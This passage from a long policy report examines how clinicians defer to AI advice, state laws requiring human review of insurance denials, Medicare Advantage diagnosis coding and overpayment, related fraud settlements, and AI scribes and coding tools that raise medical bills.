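| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If claims reviewers behaved the same way, inexperienced reviewers would stop about 20 of every 100 wrong denials that software recommended, and very experienced ones about 45. The comparison is rough because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and real software may be wrong less than 30% of the time, in which case its users might trust it even more. The radiologists also had the evidence in front of them, unlike the doctors who signed PxDx denials.

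*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chance of a right decision "by a factor of ten". (This probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.) Incorrect advice made the participants less accurate than they were without help. The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Both findings are worrying for insurers' doctors who review requests outside their own specialty. Having the software explain its answers is not a reliable remedy, because explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

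Doctors can also ignore advice they should take. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. A later randomized trial did find a modest improvement when physicians used the same kind of model on patient care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

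*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence against strong deference in real clinics. It reports a randomized trial in which some specialists saw patients with a chatbot's help and others without it. The researchers tried to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart statistically and did barely better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show how they would have handled bad advice.

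These experiments tested clinicians diagnosing patients, but an insurer's reviewers work under different pressures. The evidence from insurance is less controlled but shows that human review can change decisions. In the WISeR pilot in Texas, physicians approved more than half of the requests that had failed at the first stage. The federal inspectors who judged 13% of insurers' 2019 denials to be wrong had the patients' records and gained nothing from a denial.

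An insurer could copy Dratsch's design to test whether its reviewers catch wrong denials. It would add some denials it knows to be wrong to their queue and count how many they stop. Without such a test, a low rate of disagreement between reviewers and the software is hard to interpret, since it could mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking.

### Laws that require a human decision

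CMS confirmed in its February 2024 guidance that Medicare Advantage's rules on individual decisions and clinician review apply whether or not a plan uses software. CMS enforces these rules through audits and can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members. The rules do not protect people who get private insurance through an employer or buy their own. In traditional Medicare, WISeR separately requires a clinician to review each refusal.

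California's Health and Safety Code has long allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that AI, algorithms and other software must consider the patient's own clinical history and may not themselves deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. State regulators enforce these laws and can fine insurers. Patients in the Cigna case are trying to enforce the older provision themselves through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them sue over unlawful business practices.

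Texas went further in 2025 with SB 815, which bars companies that review care from letting an automated system make any part of an adverse decision. They may still use software for administrative work and fraud detection. The state's insurance commissioner may inspect their systems at any time.

Other states differ mainly in how much human review they require, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Arizona's HB 2175 requires medical directors to "individually review" denials, to use independent medical judgment, and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Maryland's HB 820 and Nebraska's LB 77 forbid insurers to deny, delay or change care solely because of an AI system or algorithm, and Nevada has also passed a law against relying on AI alone. In March 2026, Indiana passed a bill against automated "downcoding", in which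 an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. The bill forbids insurers to downcode on grounds of medical necessity until a person has reviewed the patient's medical record.

State laws leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. State insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, even if an insurer such as Cigna runs the plan. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state rules but not those that regulate insurance. Judge Drozd held that California's older provision regulates insurance, because it stops insurers from selling a cheaper policy under which software makes the medical decisions.

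Federal opposition to state AI laws could weaken some of these statutes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. Laws that single out AI, such as those in Maryland and Nebraska, are more obvious targets. Arizona's law and California's older provision are probably safer, since they regulate how doctors make decisions, whatever tool they use.

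### Which laws PxDx would have broken

The table assumes that PxDx worked as former employees describe it and that each law applied to the patient's plan.

| Law | Would PxDx have broken it? |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, because nobody considered the patient's history or notes |
| California's older provision | Yes, on the allegations that Judge Drozd assumed to be true |
| California's SB 1120 | Very likely, because the software used only codes and in effect made the denial |
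| Texas's SB 815 | Very likely, because the software made at least part of the decision |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Very likely, because signing 50 denials in ten seconds is not individual review |
| Maryland's HB 820 and Nebraska's LB 77 | Unclear, because Cigna could argue that the doctor's signature was a second basis for the denial |

The word "solely" is the weak point of the Maryland and Nebraska laws. Judge Drozd's reasoning about the button would help a patient there, but another court need not follow it. How a law defines the technology it covers could matter too. Cigna says in its statement that PxDx involves no algorithms or AI, only "simple sorting technology". In its answer to the California complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the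 ordinary sense, but it involves no machine learning, so a law that covered only AI might not apply to it.

Most of the state laws in the table did not exist in 2022, but California's older provision was in force, and Cigna had itself promised that a medical director would decide. Maryland's insurance regulator also told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software would have difficulty complying with a state law that already required them to be objective and flexible. Cigna's executives had wondered whether the system was legal, and one said the company's lawyers had approved it. The newer statutes make that advice harder to defend, but a shortage of laws was not the main reason PxDx lasted more than a decade. A PxDx denial letter carried a doctor's name like any other, and patients could not tell how long the doctor had spent on it.

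None of these laws would clearly stop an insurer from raising its approval threshold to send more requests to reviewers, as EviCore's former employees describe, but they do give regulators grounds to ask how those reviewers decide. Cigna already kept a spreadsheet of how many claims each medical director denied and how quickly, so an examiner who requested it could have found the problem without testing the software.

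## Diagnosis codes and insurers' payments in Medicare Advantage

Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment for tests when the bill lacked the right diagnosis code. In Medicare Advantage, a diagnosis code can also earn an insurer money, because the government pays a plan more for members whose records list costly illnesses. Insurers look for these codes by rereading medical charts, sending clinicians to members' homes and searching records with software. The codes can raise Medicare's costs even when they are accurate, and the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) expects differences in coding to cost Medicare an extra $22 billion in 2026.

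### What one more diagnosis earns

CMS calculates a plan's payment for each member roughly as

payment = base rate × risk score.

The base rate is what the plan would receive for a member with average expected costs. The risk score is the sum of weights for the member's age, sex, recorded illnesses and a few other facts, such as Medicaid eligibility. The average score in traditional Medicare is 1.0. CMS sorts diagnosis codes into groups of related conditions, each with its own weight. One year's diagnoses count toward the next year's payment.

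MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022, with each weight converted into dollars.

| What the man's records list | Added by this item | Plan's payment for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex only | $6,726 | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications | $1,284 | $8,010 |
| Vascular disease | $3,620 | $11,630 |

If a coder finds vascular disease in the man's chart, the plan receives 45% more for him, even if his care doesn't change. CMS has since revised the model that sets these amounts. MedPAC estimates that, among the 20 most common groups of conditions, each additional one raises a plan's payment by an average of about $3,400 a year.

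Plans can use part of this money to attract members. MedPAC compares two hypothetical plans whose members are equally healthy and cost $900 a month each. The first plan has an average risk score of 0.97 and can offer extra benefits worth $15 a month. The second records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and lets it offer $52. A plan with the lower score could offer only $49 even if it had the top quality rating. An insurer that does not search for codes therefore risks losing members to one that does. Some of what taxpayers overpay also reaches members, for example as vision care or lower premiums.

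### Why the weights suit traditional Medicare better

CMS sets the weights by measuring how much more traditional Medicare spends on patients with each recorded condition. Most of the diagnoses come from bills for doctors' visits and outpatient care, where payment usually depends on the procedure. Doctors had little to gain by listing every illness, so their records were incomplete, but few people had a reason to distort them. When a doctor did record an illness, she was probably treating it.

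Suppose 100 people have a certain heart condition. In 50 of them it is serious and adds $5,000 a year to the cost of their care, and their doctors record it. The other 50 have a mild form that adds no cost, and their doctors don't record it. CMS would calculate a weight worth $5,000 a year for each recorded case. If the same 100 people then join a plan that records every case, CMS pays the plan $500,000 a year for a condition that costs $250,000 to treat.

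Every code in this example is accurate. The plan has made diagnosis codes a worse proxy for cost just by recording them more thoroughly, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A false code would bring in the same $5,000. MedPAC's measure of coding intensity includes both thorough record-keeping and invented illness, and MedPAC says the available data are often not enough to tell the two apart. Its estimate therefore measures overpayment but not fraud.

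### Chart reviews, health assessments and software

In a chart review, an insurer pays people to reread medical records for diagnoses missing from the data it has sent to CMS. A diagnosis may be missing for innocent reasons, such as a doctor leaving an illness off the bill or a patient having more diagnoses than the form has room for. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks a member about her health at an annual wellness visit or a home visit the plan arranges. Traditional Medicare also offers assessments at wellness visits, but it doesn't use chart reviews.

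MedPAC searched the 2022 data for conditions that appeared in a chart review or an assessment but in no other record of care from a doctor or hospital that year.

| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one condition identified this way | 12.0 million | 7.7 million |
| Conditions identified | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Conditions with no other record that year | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
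| Payments from those conditions in 2023 | $24 billion | $15 billion |

Together the two sources brought insurers about $34 billion and accounted for about half of all coding intensity in 2023. The amounts in the table add up to more than $34 billion, presumably because some conditions count under both sources. About 80% of the assessment money came from wellness visits, so visits to members' homes brought in only about $3 billion.

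An assessment can find an illness that needs attention, and MedPAC supports using assessments for that. But if no doctor or hospital treated the illness that year, either the member went without care or the illness was mild, already over or wrongly diagnosed. MedPAC warns that assessments sometimes rely on members' own reports. An assessment late in the year could also lead to treatment the following January, which this comparison would miss.

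Some plans also send doctors a form listing conditions the plan suspects a patient has, and pay them to confirm the diagnoses, either per completed form or per code. Insurers can align doctors' incentives more closely with their own by buying practices or paying them a share of the plan's revenue. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues, which found that after doctors joined corporate primary care practices, their patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. Grasley and Guido found a similar pattern at the Colorado practice they studied.

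Software helps insurers decide whose records to search. A plan can search past claims and prescriptions for signs of an unrecorded illness. An insulin prescription, for example, probably means the member has diabetes. MedPAC reports that some plans and vendors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money, citing 2020 material from Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary, and from the data company Blue Health Intelligence. This is evidence that AI helps select charts, but not that it assigns the codes, and MedPAC does not estimate how much of the $24 billion depends on this use of AI.

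Selecting charts this way can raise payments even if reviewers correct every error they find. Suppose 1,000 charts contain 50 missing codes and 50 unsupported ones, each worth $3,400. Correcting them all would leave the plan's payment unchanged. But suppose software picks the 100 charts most likely to lack a code, and reviewers find 30 missing codes and five unsupported ones. Correcting those 35 errors raises the plan's payment by $85,000, while the other 45 unsupported codes remain in charts nobody reviewed.

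### How MedPAC arrives at $22 billion

MedPAC compares Medicare Advantage members with people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution. It assumes the two groups are equally ill on average and attributes any difference in risk scores to coding. For 2026, it projects that members' scores will be 10% higher than those of the comparison group. CMS reduces every plan's scores by 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high. That excess amounts to roughly $22 billion, based on the $540 billion or so that the same members would cost in traditional Medicare.

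Coding is the smaller of the two main reasons that Medicare pays more for members than it would in the traditional program.

| Part of MedPAC's comparison | Effect on 2026 payments |
|---|---|
| Before selection and coding | −$3 billion |
| Favorable selection | +$57 billion |
| Coding intensity | +$22 billion |
| Total | +$76 billion |

Favorable selection means that people who join Medicare Advantage tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before a plan manages their care or adds any codes.

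The coding figure is a projection from 2024 data, and MedPAC has revised such projections before. It lowered its estimate of the cost of coding in 2025 from $40 billion to $28 billion, mainly because CMS's revised diagnosis model worked better than expected and scores grew more slowly. The American Hospital Association, whose members accuse insurers of upcoding, still cited the $40 billion figure in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (August 2026).

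MedPAC's estimate would be too high if Medicare Advantage members were sicker than similar people in traditional Medicare. Laboratory data gives some reason to doubt that they are. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues, which found that diabetes was more common among members but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that insurers' payment data listed obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare's records did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Together, these findings suggest that the gap for these conditions comes from record-keeping rather than worse health. They do not show that the insurers' codes were false, because traditional Medicare's doctors may have failed to record many real cases.

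Insurers dispute the size of the effect. The memo *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. If that range describes what remains after the 5.9% reduction, it is about half of MedPAC's 4% estimate and would still imply an overpayment of about $8 billion to $11 billion. If it describes the difference before the reduction, CMS is already taking back too much. But MedPAC lists three recent studies that used different methods and all produced slightly higher estimates than its own, though for years before the revised model took effect.

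A second objection, from an industry statement in Becker's report *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, is that MedPAC's estimates do not "even attempt to capture" what beneficiaries and taxpayers gain from the program. But as the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research center, explains, MedPAC is estimating how much more Medicare pays than it would if the same people were in the traditional program. That amount is the same even if the extra benefits make it worth spending.

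### Codes that insurers added but did not delete

A diagnosis counts toward an insurer's payment only if it comes from a qualifying visit and the medical record supports it. An insurer that knowingly keeps money for an unsupported code may violate the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Whistleblowers can sue under it and receive a share of what the government recovers.

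The longest-running case is against UnitedHealth. Benjamin Poehling, a former employee, sued in 2011, and the Justice Department took over the case in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. Arnold & Porter's *Special Master Recommends Dismissing Long-Running Medicare Advantage FCA Case* (2025) describes the government's theory that UnitedHealth's chart reviews conflicted with millions of doctors' codes and that the company failed to repay Medicare for them. Becker's *UnitedHealth secures major legal victory in Medicare Advantage fraud case* puts the disputed amount at $2.1 billion for 2010 to 2017. The dispute is about what UnitedHealth did with its review results, regardless of whether software had picked the charts.

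In March 2025 Suzanne Segal, a retired judge appointed by the court as special master, recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth. Her *Report and Recommendation* (2025) concludes that the government had no evidence on two essential elements of its claim. The government's lawyers had not reviewed any of the charts at issue, according to Becker's. A reviewer can overlook a diagnosis that the chart does support, so a disagreement between a doctor and a reviewer does not prove an overpayment. The government therefore has a heavy burden, since it may have to reread the charts itself to show that an insurer ignored its own findings.

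UnitedHealth said the recommendation confirmed that its practices were lawful. The Justice Department objected, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Whistleblower case against UnitedHealth shouldn’t proceed*, and the judge was free to reject the recommendation. *DOJ Gets Extension to Respond to Recommendation in UnitedHealth Risk Adjustment Case* (Kelly, 2025) reported that the parties had proposed a trial in July 2026 if the case survived.

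The clearest allegation of one-sided review is against Aetna, which CVS owns. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. For payments in 2015, Aetna had paid coders to list every condition that members' charts supported. The government says Aetna used the lists to claim money for new codes but did not withdraw older codes that the lists did not support. The announcement describes human coders and does not mention AI.

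The settlement also covers codes for morbid obesity from 2018 to 2023, which Aetna allegedly submitted or kept for members whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with the diagnosis. If the allegation is true, Aetna could have found these inconsistencies with a simple program that compared the two entries. The settlement did not determine whether Aetna was liable.

Kaiser Permanente agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million, which the law firm Mintz (2026) calls a record, over allegations that it submitted invalid diagnosis codes from 2009 to 2018. Doctors and contractors have also faced claims. Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026) reports an August agreement with a Florida medical group that serves a retirement community. Two firms that assess members' health, and a founder of one, settled for $56.5 million after whistleblowers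 accused the firms of sending insurers false diagnoses, according to Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits*.

The settlements with Aetna, Kaiser and the Florida group total about $1.2 billion and cover many years of payments. Coding differences cost Medicare about 18 times as much in 2026 alone, so lawsuits can recover only a small part of the overpayment. The gap is not a measure of unpunished fraud, because much of that coding is lawful.

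Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May 2026 over payments from Medicaid rather than Medicare Advantage. The state's Medicaid program pays plans for older members at one of three levels, depending on an assessment in the member's home. *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company listed depression or anxiety for members who had no such diagnosis or treatment. It also says that internal reviews in 2018 and 2019 found many members wrongly placed at the highest level, and that the company neither told the state nor repaid the money. The state blames a "growth at all costs" strategy that encouraged nurses to make members look sicker, and does not mention an algorithm in its announcement.

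*Massachusetts accuses UnitedHealth unit of fraud* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the state wants repayment plus triple damages. UnitedHealthcare called the claims meritless and told the Miami Herald that the attorney general was "simply wrong".

### Repairs to the formula

The oldest fix is an across-the-board cut in risk scores, which CMS began in 2010 at 3.41%. Congress later set a minimum cut, which has been 5.9% since 2018. CMS is allowed to cut more but never has. MedPAC calculates that fully offsetting the effect of coding in 2026 would require a 9.3% cut.

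A uniform cut lowers spending but hardly changes the incentive to find more codes. After a cut of about $214, a code worth $3,620 still earns the plan about $3,400. The cut also reduces payments to plans that do not code intensively. In 2024, 16% of members were in organizations whose coding was too modest to make up for the reduction, while eight organizations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

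From 2024 to 2026, CMS phased in a revised diagnosis model, V28, that reduces the reward for particular codes. It removes some conditions that plans recorded unusually often and limits the weights of others. For example, compared with traditional Medicare, plans had reported diabetes without complications less often and diabetes with complications far more often. CMS gave all levels of diabetes the same weight, so a plan no longer gains by recording a more serious form. But CMS also pays no more for a diabetic member whose complications are real and expensive, unless those complications count as separate conditions.

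MedPAC's figures suggest that V28 has worked well so far. In 2024, members' scores would have been 18% higher than traditional Medicare's under the old model but only 9% higher under V28. The difference shrank most for the organizations that coded most intensively, and hardly changed for those that coded less than traditional Medicare. But insurers have had little time to adapt, and MedPAC's projections do not explicitly account for insurers learning which codes now raise their payments.

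CMS audits insurers to check whether medical records support the diagnosis codes they submit. For payments through 2017, it audited about 5% of contracts a year and sampled 201 members from each. Its audits of 2007 payments found overpayment rates well above 10% in most of the contracts. CMS recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it collected overpayments only for the sampled members.

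In 2023, CMS adopted a rule that would let it apply a sample's error rate to a larger group of members. If an audit found an average overpayment of $1,000 in a sample of 201 members that represents 50,000, CMS would recover about $200,000 under the old method and $50 million under the new one. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. CMS had dropped an allowance for looser documentation in traditional Medicare, and the court found that it had changed its justification for doing so without giving the public a proper chance to respond. CMS has filed a notice of appeal.

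CMS has announced that it will audit every contract, and has selected 355 for audits of payments made in 2019. Unless it can extrapolate, the additional audits will recover little. Even a perfect audit would recover nothing in the heart example, because the charts support all 100 codes.

### What CMS dropped and adopted for 2027

In January 2026, CMS proposed new weights for 2027 and a ban on some chart-review diagnoses. Average payments to plans would have risen by 0.09% under the proposal. It drew a record number of comments, nearly 47,000, according to Becker's report *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. In April, CMS dropped the new weights and adopted the ban. Payments will now rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion, and by 4.98% once expected growth in risk scores is included, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026).

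The existing weights are based on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending, while the new ones would have used 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending. CMS acknowledged in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) that a model becomes less accurate as it ages, but said it wanted to give insurers more time to adjust to V28.

Doctors in traditional Medicare recorded diagnoses more intensively in 2024 than in 2019, and CMS says this was the main reason the new weights differed. In the heart example, if those doctors began recording the mild cases too, the weight would fall to $2,500 and the plan would no longer profit by recording all 100. Keeping the old weights therefore preserves some of what plans gain from coding.

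It preserves only some because CMS also divides all scores by a factor that keeps traditional Medicare's average at 1.0. The new weights and that correction would together have lowered payments by 3.32%, according to JD Supra's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies*. The January fact sheet from CMS (2026) says that the correction would have lowered them by 1.50% under the old weights. The new weights would therefore have accounted for about 1.8 percentage points of the cut.

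Some commenters argued that the surge in spending on skin substitutes had distorted the new weights. They were right about skin conditions, whose weight would have risen by 42.9%. When CMS recalculated with skin substitute prices 90% lower, the increase fell to 9.5%. But this correction changed members' risk scores by only 0.1% overall, so the distortion was a weak reason to abandon the whole update.

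The ban covers "unlinked" chart reviews, in which the insurer submits a diagnosis without identifying the visit it came from. CMS makes an exception for members who have switched insurers, according to its implementation guidance. In January, before it added the exception, CMS estimated that the ban would lower average payments by 1.53%, or roughly $8 billion. Most commenters opposed a ban without exceptions. They said that technical problems sometimes prevent insurers from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit, and that smaller plans would suffer most.

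One commenter warned that plans could avoid the ban by linking the same diagnoses to visits. CMS replied that it wanted to know which service each diagnosis came from, so that it could check whether the diagnosis met its rules, and that it did not intend the ban to lower risk scores by any particular amount. Knowing the service should make false codes easier to catch, but diagnoses from linked chart reviews still count toward risk scores, as do those that appear only in a health assessment.

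CMS also kept the across-the-board cut at 5.9%. It called this "sufficient" based on its own analysis, but the announcement does not include the calculation. MedPAC would instead exclude diagnoses that appear only in assessments or chart reviews, use two years of records so that fewer chronic illnesses go unrecorded in traditional Medicare, and then adjust for any remaining difference. That adjustment could be larger for plans that code more intensively. Several commenters asked for a tiered cut of this kind, and CMS said it would continue to monitor coding trends.

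## AI note-taking and coding software in hospitals and clinics

Insurers that search old charts for diagnoses depend on what doctors wrote, and hospitals and clinics now have software that does much of that writing. An ambient scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, and coding software uses the note to propose a bill. Bills tend to rise when doctors adopt these tools. Insurers blame inflated records, while hospitals say doctors used to leave out illnesses they had treated.

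### From conversation to claim

GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short technology review, describes the process. The scribe records the conversation and uses generative AI to write a summary, which the clinician should check. A human coder then turns the note into billing codes, often choosing from software suggestions. Newer programs can assign the codes on their own. In an American Medical Association survey that GAO cites, 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or coding in 2026, up from 21% in 2024.

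Most doctors want AI scribes because they dislike paperwork. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of five hospitals in which scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 16 minutes a day, or 10%.

Revenue can influence clinical notes before anyone sends a bill. Clinicians in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described AI scribe features that structured notes around medical decision-making, which helps set the price of an office visit. Software can also prompt doctors for missing details. Before generative AI, hospital record systems already reminded doctors to add diagnoses that raise risk scores, according to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025).

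Coding software can suggest diagnoses that nobody mentioned. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that scan notes and laboratory results for conditions that would move a hospital stay into a better-paid category. Software can also fill in the billing level for a visit, which the doctor can then accept. If doctors defer to the software the way radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions about mammograms, a default level that is slightly too high could raise thousands of bills.

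Like insurers' chart reviews, prompts can bias the record even if each one is correct, because they may fix only the errors that cost the clinic money.

### One visit at two prices

Office visits are billed at one of five levels. Since 2021, the level has depended on how long the visit took or how complex the doctor's decisions were. For example, a patient with stable diabetes and stable high blood pressure might come for a routine check, and the doctor renews the medicine for each. If the doctor is in a hurry and writes only about the diabetes, the note shows one stable chronic illness and supports level 3. An AI scribe that heard the whole conversation would also include the high blood pressure, and a note with two stable chronic illnesses and a prescription supports level 4.

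In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes, research chief at the data company Trilliant Health, illustrated such a change with a $100 visit that becomes a $130 visit. Medicare prices services in relative value units (RVUs) and paid about $32 for each in 2025, so the $30 difference is a little less than one RVU. A doctor with 2,000 visits a year would bring in another $6,000 if a tenth of them moved up a level.

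In this example the higher bill is correct, and the doctor would have undercharged without the scribe. But suppose she never discussed or treated the patient's blood pressure, and the scribe copied it from an old problem list and wrote "stable, continue treatment". The clinic would still receive $130, and the two claims would look the same to the insurer.

### Vendors' promises and measured gains

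Vendors increasingly sell these tools as a source of income. Dai and colleagues quote a July 2025 announcement in which Ambience Healthcare said its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance". They argue that vendors compete on what they do with the transcript because basic transcription is becoming a commodity, which Doximity already gives away. Riverside Health in Virginia, using another vendor's scribe, reported 11% more relative value units (RVUs) for physicians' work and 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

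Wennberg and colleagues cite one vendor's claim that its scribe earns hospitals an extra $13,000 per clinician per year. A coding vendor advertises a return of $5 for every $1 spent. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year.

Advertising does not show that a vendor trained its software to raise revenue. But a hospital could produce the same result by trying several scribes and buying the one that leads to the highest bills, which would favor software that inflates notes even if no engineer intended it. Hospitals do consider other things, though, and one clinician in the study of documentation failures said that discussions after a trial of three scribes focused on "pricing, quality, usability, and compliance".

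The most careful measurement found a much smaller financial gain than vendors advertise. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. They compared changes in adopters' billing with changes in other physicians' billing over the same weeks, to remove trends that affected everyone. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 rates. This is less than a quarter of the $13,000 claim, though part of the gap may be because commercial insurers pay more than Medicare.

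Some of the increase came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week, or 2.8% more according to UCSF, which implies a total of about 29 visits a week. They also billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit, worth about $1.30. Over 29 visits, that adds roughly 1.1 RVUs a week, so higher billing per visit probably accounts for a large part of the gain, although the margin of error is wide.

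Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other physicians'. This is weak evidence that the codes were accurate, because insurers rarely read the notes before paying. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The university's researchers could not determine whether the additional RVUs came from more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

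AI scribes do not increase every diagnosis. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared groups of roughly 5,000 primary care visits. Doctors recorded a depression-related code in 9% of visits with an AI scribe, 12% with a remote human scribe, and 11% to 12% with no scribe. Antidepressant prescriptions did not differ significantly. The AI scribes may have missed some depression, or doctors may have used them with different patients, but a tool that simply added diagnoses would have led to a higher rate of depression codes.

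### Visit levels at six health systems

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced using ambient scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

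The study had no comparison group, and most of the period it covered came before ambient scribes were common, since adoption sped up only around 2024. The 2021 change in the billing rules also affected every clinic. Trilliant's earlier research found that level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% in physicians' offices nationwide between 2018 and 2023. The increase at the six systems was not much larger, over a period one year longer, so much of it would probably have happened without scribes.

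Trilliant concludes that better records are a more likely explanation than fraud. It argues that AI follows the billing rules more consistently than people do, and that fraud at unrelated health systems would require some kind of conspiracy. Neither argument is strong. A language model drafts a note by predicting likely text, so it can get the facts wrong even if the program that codes the note follows fixed rules. Unrelated hospitals can also respond to the same payment incentive without conspiring. Oakes told Healthcare Innovation that there was no hard evidence for either explanation. Oakes also said that hospitals and health systems are generally Trilliant's primary customers.

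### Anemia after childbirth

The insurers' main evidence comes from Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. The association represents 34 insurance companies, which pay less if hospitals use fewer costly codes. Wennberg and colleagues analyzed hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 among members of plans covering about 62 million people.

Insurers usually pay hospitals a set amount for each stay, and they pay more if the codes show complications or other serious conditions. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of these complex stays grew most, it rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers grouped hospitals by how much this share had grown. They estimate that coding caused about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between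 2023 and 2024, or about 1.8 percentage points.

The researchers looked more closely at anemia from blood loss after childbirth, which can move a stay into a better-paid category. They compared the diagnosis with blood transfusions, which claims record reliably.

| Maternity stays | Anemia coded, spring 2022 | Anemia coded, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
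| Hospitals where anemia codes rose by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Per 1,000 births, the first group recorded 83 more cases of anemia but only four more transfusions. These hospitals had started with about half the other hospitals' rate of recorded anemia. Around half of their increase only brought them level, which fits the theory that they had been leaving the diagnosis out. The rest took them well above the other hospitals, which is harder to explain by earlier omissions.

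Requiring a transfusion is also too strict a test for this kind of anemia. In *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026), Keisha Downes, who oversees coding at the hospital system Beth Israel Lahey Health, calls transfusion "one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold". Under the coding guidelines she cites, a hospital may record a condition that needed only tests or closer monitoring. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* adds that this anemia is a common secondary diagnosis, especially after a cesarean section.

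The strongest evidence of inflation comes from an audit of one hospital system, because the audit included a review of patients' charts. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity stays with this diagnosis rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. A Blue Cross insurer had its own obstetrician review cases and found that fewer than 20% met established criteria for the condition. The insurer had a financial interest in the result and chose one of the country's most extreme hospital systems, so the finding does not apply to hospitals in general. The insurer also did not report how many charts it reviewed.

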